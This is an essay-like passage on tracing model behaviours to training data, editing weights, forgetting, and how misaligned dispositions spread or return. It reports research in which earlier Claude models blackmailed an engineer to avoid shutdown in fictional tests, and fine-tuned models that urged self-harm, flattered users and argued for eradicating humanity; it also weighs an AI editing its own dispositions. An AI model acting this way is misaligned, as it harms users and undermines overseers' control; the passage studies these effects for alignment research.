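The obvious way to test whether a training example contributed to a behaviour is to retrain the network without it and see what changes. Doing this for every example would take one training run per example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They compare the direction in which an example pushes the weights with the direction that would strengthen the behaviour, and give the example a high score if the two agree.

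In the two-weight network from earlier, curiosity was 2*a* + *b*, so the direction that strengthens it is (2, 1). An example that pushes the weights by (1, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and one that pushes them by (1, −2) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. But (1, 1) is also the direction that strengthens double-checking, so an example that taught the network to double-check its work would be listed as a source of its curiosity. The example did make the network more curious, but only through entanglement, so we would learn little from it about what curiosity was good for.

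The full formula also corrects for curvature, which is how sharply the error rises as the weights move in different directions. This correction needs a table with a row and a column for every weight, or 10<sup>18</sup> entries for a network with a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks.

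In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of whether the highest-scoring examples were the ones a model had learned from. They trained small language models on text with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, to check that the models had learned it from those sentences. Then they counted how many of the ten top-scoring sentences contained it. The share was as high as 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. In the Wikipedia model, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris but not France.

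The method may not fully explain the poor result on facts. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences that supported the facts, accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.7 percentage points, from 18.8%. The filter may have missed some sentences, but a network can apparently learn a fact without a short list of grounds for it.

Repetition makes a fact's sources harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. With one document per fact, TRAK, a standard attribution method, found the right document about 90% of the time. With fifty documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Maureen has presumably come across the location of Athens in hundreds of places, and a network's sources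 for such a common fact may be among the hardest to trace.

Yu and colleagues found a partial remedy. The usual measure of error weakens a word's effect on the weights as the model becomes more confident of that word. At 99% confidence, only a hundredth of the effect remains, so the words the model has learned best contribute little to a document's score. They removed this weakening and scored each document by its most influential words instead of averaging over all of them. Across six methods, this raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, though they still advise caution in real use.

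An AI reviewing its impulses would care more about dispositions than facts, and the evidence that dispositions can be traced to training data is more encouraging. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that was half harmless and half bad, such as dangerous medical advice, which made the models malicious in other contexts too. They then ranked the examples by their influence on an internal direction associated with malice. Retraining without the top-ranked examples made the models much less malicious, and training on only the top 10 to 20% could make them more malicious than training on everything, so the ranking must have identified real causes. But these were small datasets with a known problem, and a disposition that arose over a large model's whole training would probably be much harder to trace.

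It would also take much longer. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions, not counting the curvature calculation. At that rate, ten million examples would take about 134 days on the same hardware. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the malicious direction took 57 seconds, or under a week for ten million, but it sometimes failed entirely when the training data didn't look malicious, as with wrong answers to mathematics problems. Confirming an attribution by retraining takes additional computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), it took about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time, over three times as much as Sindlinger and colleagues used for their whole study.

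### Keeping a log during training

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by keeping better records. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged which examples a model saw in further training, in what order and with what random settings. X could then repeat the training with chosen examples blanked out. In models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the resulting weights were bit-for-bit identical to those from a separate run without the examples. The log was 0.02% to 0.2% of the size of one saved copy of the model, but the method also requires a copy saved before the first unwanted example.

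Keeping the log takes little storage, but using it can take a lot of computation. The rerun has to start before the first unwanted example, and if the examples are scattered, one of them is likely to come early. For *m* examples at random points in a single pass through the data, the rerun repeats on average about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the training, which is half for one example and 95% for twenty. If curiosity came from thousands of scattered examples, finding out what the AI would be like without them would mean repeating nearly all of the training. So Gärdenfors was wrong about which part of the process uses the most resources, at least for machines of this kind.

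Developers could also keep a simpler record, such as a running total of how hard each example pushed the weights. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) describes such a total, which adds little computation to training. It would help identify influential examples but would not show what the model learned from them.

Whether an AI's justifications are lost therefore depends partly on which records its developers choose to keep, and they have to choose before training. The weights never contain a list of reasons, and nobody can replay a training run exactly if the developers didn't log it. If they kept only the data, they can estimate where a behaviour came from, but with very uneven accuracy. If they kept nothing, the AI is in much the same position as Maureen. A self-modifying AI can at least log its own later edits, as Zhang and Li's system does.

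Even a perfect log would record only the causes of an AI's dispositions, not their justifications. Suppose an AI learned that its curiosity came from ten thousand examples in which it was rewarded for opening unfamiliar files. It would still have to judge whether opening them had been a good idea. But it could also discover that a faulty grading program had given the rewards, and it would then lose Harman's permission to keep the impulse. An AI with such a log could not defend its curiosity by saying that the reasons were lost. It could argue only that looking them up would take more work than it was worth, and it would have to show this separately for each disposition, since some are far easier to trace than others.

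## What rewriting facts does to the rest of a network

An AI that has found out where its curiosity came from and decided to remove it would still have to change weights that also serve its other behaviours. Most of the evidence about the resulting damage comes from experiments that teach models new facts, because researchers can easily test whether a model has learned a new fact and still knows the old ones.

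### How a change spreads

Training on a behaviour moves the weights in the direction that changes that behaviour fastest. In the two-weight network from earlier, the direction for curiosity is (2, 1) and the direction for double-checking is (1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives an overlap of 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 between the two directions, and 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 between curiosity and itself. So for every point of curiosity that training removes, double-checking falls by three fifths of a point.

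In a real network this sum is accurate only for small steps, because the directions shift as the weights change. A small step leaves a second behaviour unchanged only if the two directions are at right angles.

Direct editing calculates the new weights with a formula instead of training the network gradually. A layer might receive a list of numbers that represents the Louvre and multiply it by the layer's weights to produce a second list, which later layers use to determine the city. To make the network place the Louvre in Rome, the simplest editing methods add just enough to the weights to change that second list. But the addition applies to everything that passes through the layer. If the numbers for the Prado overlap with those for the Louvre by a tenth, the Prado's output moves a tenth as far towards Rome as the Louvre's does. Practical methods try to keep other outputs unchanged, with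 mixed success.

### Changing an output and revising a belief

Edits can also change too little. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing a model's facts is a form of belief revision and has the same unsolved problems. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else. Harman's rule of making the smallest change does not distinguish between the first two, since each changes one belief about nationality.

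Hase and colleagues also doubt that models learn any procedure for revising their beliefs. Editing a model typically means taking a few training steps to make one answer more probable, such as the title of Beyoncé's latest album. This is much the same as the model's original training, which teaches it to predict words in a fixed body of text and never requires it to adjust its other beliefs in response to new information. The doubt is not conclusive, because models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning, which looks like a rudimentary form of belief revision.

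Hase and colleagues trained a small model with 83 million weights on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts make others likely, such as where a person studied and what they do for a living. The researchers could then calculate what a perfectly rational reader would believe after learning a new fact, and compare the edited model with that reader.

The edits succeeded every time, and accuracy on facts about other subjects stayed at 91% to 92%. But when the new fact should have changed the answer to another question about the same subject, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. After one edit changed the university a woman had attended, the model gave the new university but still said she was a Hollywood producer, although the change made it more likely that she was a politician. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

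An edit to a network's weights can disturb unrelated behaviours and fail to change others that should change as a result. For example, an AI that removed its curiosity by editing its weights might still set aside an hour a day for unfamiliar files, even though it no longer wanted to open them.

Hase and colleagues also complain that they knew of no comparison of editing methods that held computation equal, and of only one paper that even reported running times. A method could look better simply because it used more computation to keep the model's beliefs consistent. They see a deeper problem for AI agents, which have other work to do and should not spend all their time making their beliefs consistent. People sensibly stop when their beliefs are good enough, like the scientists who left Kelvin's contradiction alone. But without knowing how much computation each gain in consistency takes, nobody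 can say where an AI should stop.

### How the damage adds up

Suppose each edit moves some unrelated behaviour by one unit. If the movements are equally likely to go up or down, most of them cancel, and after 1,000 edits the behaviour has typically moved about 32 units, the square root of 1,000. If they all go the same way, it has moved 1,000 units. Edits made by the same method to similar facts have a lot in common, so their effects probably cancel less than random ones would. Each new edit can also overwrite the ones before it.

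The gradual forgetting in Zweiger and colleagues' self-adapting model, SEAL, is a mild version of this. They measured it over eight passages, with standard errors mostly around three percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than the change at any single step.

SEAL is also relevant to the worry about a missing procedure for revision. Reinforcement learning taught the model to write better training material, so it learned something about how to update itself. But the reward depended only on how well the model answered questions about the new passage, so nothing encouraged it to protect what it already knew. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising the loss of earlier knowledge in future.

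Learning many passages together seems to disrupt a network less than learning them one after another. SEAL answered 43.8% of the questions correctly when it trained on 200 passages at once, compared with 47.0% when it trained on a single passage. Zweiger and colleagues think interference probably explains the difference. The comparison is inexact because the model wrote five sets of notes per passage for the larger run. A version without the reinforcement learning did slightly better with 200 passages than with one.

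How a model learns each new fact can matter far more than how many facts it learns. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, in two formats. In the other, it trained on 24 different examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen when trained on repeated statements, and 46% when trained on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

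O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied examples fix a fact more firmly in a network. They taught a model one fact and then ten more, and varied the training for the first fact and the later ones separately.

| Training for the first fact | Training for the ten later facts | Correct answers about the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | Repeated statements | 9.0% |
| Varied examples | Repeated statements | 7.8% |
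| Repeated statement | Varied examples | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | Varied examples | 44.2% |

How the model learned the later facts mattered, while the training for the first fact made no clear difference. Any careless later change may therefore put a disposition at risk, however well the original training established it.

The experiment does not show why repeated statements do so much harm. Repeated statements also moved the weights further than varied examples did, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for that. Overlap between successive changes, at least as they measured it, does not seem to be the main cause. The overlap was already small, and when they cut it by more than half, accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

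The model had not entirely lost the forgotten facts. In 54 cases where the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it still assigned a higher probability to a plain statement of that fact than it had before learning it. Typically, 69% of the original increase remained. About two thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later, so the newer fact may have interfered with the older one. O'Neill and colleagues do not claim that the old answers could be recovered. If they could, the damage would be easier to repair than one would expect from the test scores.

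Damage may also build up for a long time before anyone can see it. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT, a popular direct-editing method, to make 2,000 edits to a model with 8 billion weights, in twenty rounds of a hundred. For about ten rounds, the edits worked and the model kept its general abilities. Then both editing success and general abilities declined rapidly, and by the twentieth round they had almost entirely collapsed.

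Their explanation relies on splitting a layer's table of weights into a sum of simple operations. Each operation measures how much of one pattern is in the input, multiplies that amount by a fixed number, and adds that much of another pattern to the output. These patterns are called singular directions, and the ones with the largest multipliers are dominant. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the layers from only the dominant operations that made up 5% of the total strength, the model kept about 63% of its original performance. Much of its general ability therefore lies in a few directions.

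These directions slowly turned as the edits accumulated, and by the twentieth round they were almost at right angles to where they had started. The turning and the collapse happened together, but that alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Zhang and colleagues also found that models kept working through much longer sequences of edits when the parts of each edit that touched the dominant directions were removed, which makes it more likely that the turning causes the collapse.

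If damage can grow like this, the disruption an edit causes depends on how many edits came before it, so no single figure can measure it. The hundredth edit may do no visible harm, while the twelve-hundredth, made in the same way to a similar fact, may help ruin the model.

### Damage that the usual tests miss

Researchers normally check whether an edited model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is reworded, and answers unrelated questions as it did before. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, shows that a model can pass these checks and still be unable to judge evidence reliably.

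Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, and sometimes a document contradicts the answer stored in the model's weights. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and tested whether they changed which answer the model favored on 174 facts that none of the edits were about. For each fact, Anand gave the model passages that agreed with the stored answer, reported a genuine update, made a false claim, or made a false claim with a show of authority. Anand then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the stored answer and the rival answer before and after the edits.

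The test also measured how well the model's confidence in its decisions predicted whether they were right. If a system answers only the questions on which the model is most confident and passes the rest to a person, its error rate depends on where the cutoff is set, so Anand averaged the error rate over every cutoff. The table shows how much this average rose, along with two measures of general ability. The general test consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point in a text, so a lower figure is better.

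| Change to the model | General test | Perplexity | Rise in average error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise as large as the edits | 62.5% | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 edits by gentle fine-tuning | 62.75% | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 1,000 edits by MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Much stronger random noise | 37.25% | 26.0 | 8.8 |

Gentle fine-tuning left the general test score unchanged, but the model became much worse at judging which answer to believe. Among the quarter of decisions on which it was most confident, errors rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. The general test could have missed a real change of a point or two, because all of Anand's scores are multiples of a quarter of a percentage point, which suggests a test of only 400 questions. Fine-tuning also tripled perplexity, so it damaged the model in other ways. But the rise in perplexity does not explain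 the worse judgement, since MEMIT raised perplexity only slightly and harmed the model's judgement almost as much.

Of the two editing methods, fine-tuning made the model favour its own memory, while MEMIT made it favour the documents. Both methods also made its preferences vary much less from fact to fact, so it distinguished less between the situations it faced. In a deliberately hard test, where every search returned one correct, one outdated and one misleading document, accuracy fell from 59% to about 46%.

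To find the source of the damage, Anand also applied MEMIT's changes to each of the five edited layers separately, starting from the original model each time. Each change alone had almost no effect, and the five effects added up to less than a tenth of the effect of all five changes together, so testing them separately would have made the edit look safe.

In a different model, the same 1,000 edits raised the average error rate by 4.7, 9.0 or 14.9 points, depending on their order. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, scores on the general test fell to the level of guessing, although the edited facts were all still in place. The damage from an edit is therefore hard to predict, since it depends on what else has changed and when. An AI weighing the benefits of a change against the damage would probably underestimate the damage if it relied on the usual tests.

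### How large is a revision?

Harman measured a change of view by counting the beliefs added and dropped. The obvious counterpart for a network is the distance its weights have moved, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Even in the two-weight network, the distance the weights move is a poor guide to the effect on behaviour. Removing curiosity changed the weights by (−2, −1). A change of (1, −2) covers the same distance but leaves curiosity untouched, lowers double-checking by one point and lowers asking by three. On a larger scale, Anand's random noise moved the weights as far as the edits did but caused about a twentieth of the harm. A random direction among millions or billions of weights is nearly at right angles to the direction of any particular behaviour, so moving the weights that way probably disturbs no behaviour much. An edit works only if it moves the weights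 in a direction to which the network's outputs are sensitive.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they added disturbances of equal size to different singular directions. Disturbances in the dominant directions sharply reduced the model's performance, while those in the weakest directions had little or no effect. A network can therefore change a great deal by Harman's kind of count while its weights barely change, or change little by that count while its weights change a lot.

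A better measure looks at what the network does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared many ways of fine-tuning a model on a new task and looked for a quantity that would predict how much it forgot about its old ones. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one. For a single input, the formula is

D = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

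where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives to an output *y*, *q*(*y*) is the probability that the new model gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues average this over inputs from the new task.

Suppose an AI used to open half the unfamiliar files it came across. If it now opens 60% of them, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 with natural logarithms. If it opens 90%, the divergence is about 0.51, which is 25 times as large for a change in probability only four times as large. The divergence becomes infinite if the new model never does something the old one sometimes did, so the measure is especially sensitive to the loss of old behaviour.

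To compare this measure with others, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a very small network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They then trained it further on the digits alone, to classify each as odd or even, and checked how well it still recognised clothes. The divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Three measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In language models with 3 billion weights, the divergence accounted for 71%.

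A second experiment suggests that the connection is more than a coincidence. In the odd-or-even task, any even digit is a correct answer for an even digit, and likewise for odd digits, so a network can get every question right in many ways. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network on the set of correct answers that they calculated would change its outputs least. It forgot less than under any other training they tried.

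Surprisingly, a measurement on the new task predicts losses on old ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rule did not always hold in experiments on models with up to 8 billion weights. Still, the evidence that the divergence predicts these losses is much better than the evidence that distance does.

In the curiosity case, an AI that replaced its impulse with an explicit calculation would still open many of the same files. If most of its decisions stayed the same, the divergence would be small, and the rule would predict little forgetting even if the weights had to move a long way. If the AI had been wasting most of its time on useless files, the replacement would be a much larger revision, but the AI would also gain more from it.

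Like Harman's count, the divergence measures how much has changed, not whether the change is an improvement. If Hase and colleagues' model had correctly revised its answer about the woman's occupation, its outputs would have changed more, and a rule of minimizing the divergence would penalize that. The divergence also gives little weight to rare situations. Responding wrongly to fire alarms after an update would barely increase the divergence if the model rarely encountered them.

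### From a thousand edits to one

The argument for conservatism concerns an AI considering whether to change one particular disposition. Most of these experiments instead changed long series of facts, in models with at most 8 billion weights. Nearly all of them used a fixed procedure, with no step for undoing harmful changes. An AI that could choose among methods, test the result and restore a saved copy should do better.

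Interference seems a weak reason to avoid editing single facts. Hase and colleagues' edits barely affected other subjects, and Zhang and colleagues' model visibly declined only after hundreds of edits. If removing a model's curiosity were like editing it to say that the Louvre is in Rome, the damage would be negligible.

But one revision can also mean one round of training, which can do a great deal of harm. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to answer general-knowledge questions, using answers from a larger model. Its score on those questions rose by 11 percentage points, but its average score on other tasks fell by 38.5. When the same model was trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers, it improved slightly more on the target questions and lost nothing on the other tasks. An impulse affects behaviour in far more situations than a fact does, so removing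 an impulse is probably more like a round of training. The damage would then depend largely on how the AI removed it, and if a careful method was available, the AI could not cite the damage from a careless one as a reason to keep the impulse.

There is less evidence about deliberate edits by capable models. Fan and colleagues' model and Zhang and Li's procedure both found edits that helped, but tested them on problems with known answers. Anand's model would have passed such a test too, so these successes do not show that the edits left everything else intact.

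A defender of conservatism could reply that long series of edits are the right comparison. An AI that keeps running for years will notice many things about itself that it would like to improve. Each change may look harmless when judged separately, but together they may ruin it. A general reluctance to make changes would protect it from this, much as a household might do better with a rule against small luxuries than by judging each purchase separately.

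This is a good reason to make fewer changes, but it doesn't support any particular disposition. If an AI can safely make only a few hundred edits, it should use them where they do the most good. To decide whether changing its curiosity should be one of those edits, it has to compare how much curiosity wastes with how much its other faults waste.

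## What happens when the target is a disposition and not a fact

Editing a fact about the Louvre should affect only answers about the Louvre. A disposition such as curiosity or a habit of flattery can affect almost anything an AI does, so we might expect dispositions to be much more entangled than facts. Experiments in teaching models to behave badly mostly support this. But when models were taught to behave well, the good behaviour often appeared only in situations like those in the training examples.

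### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the interests or intentions of the people a model is supposed to serve. Kowal and colleagues produced another example when they used dangerous medical advice to make models malicious.

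Betley's group also fine-tuned the model on nearly the same code, presented as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that most of the broad misbehaviour then disappeared. The model must therefore have learned something other than how to write bad code.

"Broad" here means that the misbehaviour appears in many subjects, not in most answers. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

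A single rate of misbehaviour also doesn't show which kinds a model has picked up. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They left out questions about the subject of the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in very different ways. An AI that checked only the overall rate after changing itself would not know which behaviours had changed.

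For almost every dataset, Domingues and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers. These models barely changed, so the bad answers seem to be responsible, rather than fine-tuning itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, got a less reassuring result with chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than training on the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Part of the effect may therefore be ordinary forgetting, in which new training weakens the good behaviour the model learned earlier.

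### The persona subspace

Such a narrow lesson may spread for two main reasons. Behaviours that share weights may simply interfere with each other, or the examples may serve as evidence about the character the model is playing. An assistant that slips security holes into a trusting customer's code is probably careless or malicious in other matters too, but writing the same code for a security course doesn't suggest either trait. On this account, the model already has some representation of a bad character, and the training only makes it use that representation.

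Nadaf looked for such a representation in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes on its way from a particular input to an output. These change from one question to the next, while the weights stay the same. The numbers that stood for the Louvre inside a layer, for example, were activations.

You can picture a list of three numbers as a point in a room, with one corner as the origin. A subspace is then a line or a flat surface through that corner, such as the vertical line. Blocking a subspace means removing the part of the activations that lies along it. If the activations are (3, 4, 7) and the third number is the height, blocking the vertical line leaves (3, 4, 0). In a real model the lists have thousands of entries, and the interesting directions usually mix many of them.

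To find the right directions, Nadaf used an open model with 14 billion weights that nobody had yet trained to misbehave. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Because only the instruction differed, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, including code and sports, and kept four directions out of 5,120 for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. So the model represented recklessness in much the same way whatever the subject, before any bad training.

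Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice in one area and blocked the subspace in different places. A second model rated the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions. The two figures without blocking differ slightly because the activation and weight experiments trained different sets of weights.

| What Nadaf blocked during training | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (activation experiment) | 27.7% |
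| The persona subspace in the activations | 0.0% |
| A random subspace of the same size in the activations | 27.5% |
| Nothing (weight experiment) | 26.7% |
| The persona subspace in the weight gradient | 26.6% |

The weight gradient is the direction in which training moves the weights. Blocking the subspace in the gradient stopped certain weights from changing along the persona directions, but the model still became misaligned. Other changes during training evidently made the model use those directions. Even without training, adding the subspace to the original model's activations produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

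Removing the disposition afterwards was much harder than preventing it. Blocking the subspace in the activations of an already misaligned model removed only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights, but none removed the disposition. One subtracted the persona part of training's change to the weights, but this part was only 0.3% of the change. Another cleared the subspace from the weights that write into it, but pushing the edited model's activations in the persona direction as hard as before still made it misbehave. All three edits used the same method to translate directions in the activations into directions in the weights, so a better method might work.

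This result is discouraging for an AI trying to change itself, because it might identify an impulse precisely in its activations and still be unable to find which weights to change. Fan and colleagues' model did manage to get from activations to weights for its tendency to go on too long, so it is sometimes possible.

The successful block also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so it did not separate the broad disposition from the narrow one. Nadaf cannot rule out that the block removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. A milder intervention kept training away from a set of weight directions shared by several misaligned models. With it, the model's score for portraying a capable bad character on request, as a novelist might ask it to, fell from 9.31 to 3.50. With an equally strong constraint on random directions, the score was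 9.56.

These results come from one model, and the case for the character account has a gap. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on Betley's code, the version trained on the security-course material misbehaved at least as often (4.5% to 8.0%) as the version trained on plain insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%). The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measure, based on how the first training step changed the probabilities of good and bad answers. The evidence that the subspace matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why training makes the model use it.

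### Learning the narrow lesson alone

If a model could learn to give bad financial advice and nothing else, wide entanglement would result from careless training. To look for such a model, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They then checked whether any run had learned the advice as well as another run but behaved clearly better on other subjects.

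Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found no schedule of steps that clearly taught a model the narrow data without also making it misbehave elsewhere. The differences between runs shrank as they tested more questions, and in most of their experiments a model that learned the narrow data better also misbehaved more elsewhere. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce the broad change by default. But they varied only the schedule in this search, so a method that explicitly penalised changes on other subjects might still find a narrow solution.

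The misbehaviour also varied by question. On a scale where 100 is harmless, a misaligned model could average 73 on one question and 99 on another. The activations that a question produced before the fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of this variation. An AI considering a change might therefore be able to predict some of the questions on which the change would do harm, and test those first.

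### Drifting back

A disposition can also come back after its removal. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. They call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the softer spring stretches more. In the comparison, stiffness corresponds to the amount of data behind a behaviour, and the stretch to how much the behaviour changes:

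(data in pre-training) × (change in pre-trained behaviour) = (data in later training) × (change in later behaviour)

If a model's pre-training used a thousand times as much data as its training in good behaviour, a small disturbance should change the good behaviour a thousand times as much as it changes what the model learned in pre-training. Ji and colleagues derive this from a simplified model of training as data compression, so the exact proportion may not hold in practice.

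In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training error was lower for the later copies trained on earlier answers, though sometimes only barely. They infer that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. The inference is a little hasty, because the error also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier copies may have written more predictable ones.

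Ji and colleagues' other main experiment is more convincing. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation, and then on a much smaller number of unsafe ones. The models that had seen the most safe examples behaved best at first, but deteriorated fastest and ended up worse. O'Neill and colleagues' result with invented facts was similar in that thorough early training did not protect a fact from careless training later. The effect in Ji and colleagues' experiments grew with the size of the model and the amount of pre-training. But the largest model they tested for this had only 7 billion weights, so the trend may not continue in today's much larger models.

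The drift also depends on the examples used in later training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that most of the drift comes from examples far from what the model would have said. Choosing examples closer to the model's own responses might therefore avoid much of the problem.

Because of elasticity, how hard a disposition is to change depends on where it came from. If an AI's curiosity came from pre-training, removing it may take a lot of work, and the AI may have to repeat some of that work after every later round of training. If it came from a few thousand fine-tuning examples, removing it may be easy, and the AI might even have to work to keep it. Harman could assume that keeping a belief takes no effort, because a person who does nothing will usually go on believing that Athens is in Greece. But a model that is still being trained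 may lose a disposition if it does nothing.

### Good behaviour that stays narrow

By contrast, Lindsey (2026), an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training in good behaviour often carries over poorly to new situations. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied one such failure. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their training in good behaviour had consisted of conversations, but in these tests they were using tools and acting on their own. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the training had not covered this kind of situation, so the models fell back on what pre-training had taught them about how AIs behave in stories.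 The models misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

Their first remedy was to train the model on situations similar to the test. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over three kinds of test. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

| Further training | Tokens of training text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
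| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptations similar to those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining the values involved | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right behaviour had surprisingly little effect. Explanations helped far more, but training on situations like the test did not make the model behave better in separate audits. Training on conversations in which the model gave ethical advice did improve its behaviour there, even though those conversations involved no temptation and no tool use. The quality of the conversations mattered a great deal. Misaligned behaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement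 of how Claude should act).

Training on both documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the model sometimes gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself, so it had not fully taken on the character the documents described.

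OpenAI had less success with documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Documents about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference in more realistic tests. The later training may explain some of the disagreement with Kutasov and colleagues, whose later training used exercises aimed at harmlessness.

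A model's earlier training can also determine what it learns from the same examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical later training in good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on first. The examples alone are therefore not enough to predict how far training on them will generalise.

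The character account may explain why bare examples of insecure code generalise so widely while bare examples of resisting temptation hardly generalise at all. If a model already expects its character to behave well, it learns little about that character from one more good deed, but a bad deed is surprising and calls for a larger revision. Similarly, people learn more about a colleague from one theft than from a hundred days of not stealing. Ji and colleagues would instead say that misbehaviour is easier because it is a step back towards pre-training.

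The contrast also partly reflects what the researchers hoped for. The two changes are about the same size, but a rise in misaligned answers from almost nothing to 6% looks alarmingly broad, while a fall from 22% to 15% looks disappointingly narrow. The evidence does not show that dispositions are always more entangled than facts, or always less. Some dispositions affect almost everything a model does, and others depend on details as small as whether the model has tools or what its name is.

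### What follows for the argument from cost

Suppose an AI flatters people in all its work, praising weak business plans, careless code and mistaken diagnoses. Removing this habit would change its answers in all these areas, and somebody would have to check them. But until the habit is removed, the AI also gives bad advice in all these areas. The habit's wide reach increases both the work of removing it and the harm of keeping it, so a defender of conservatism can fairly count the work against revision only if they also count the harm.

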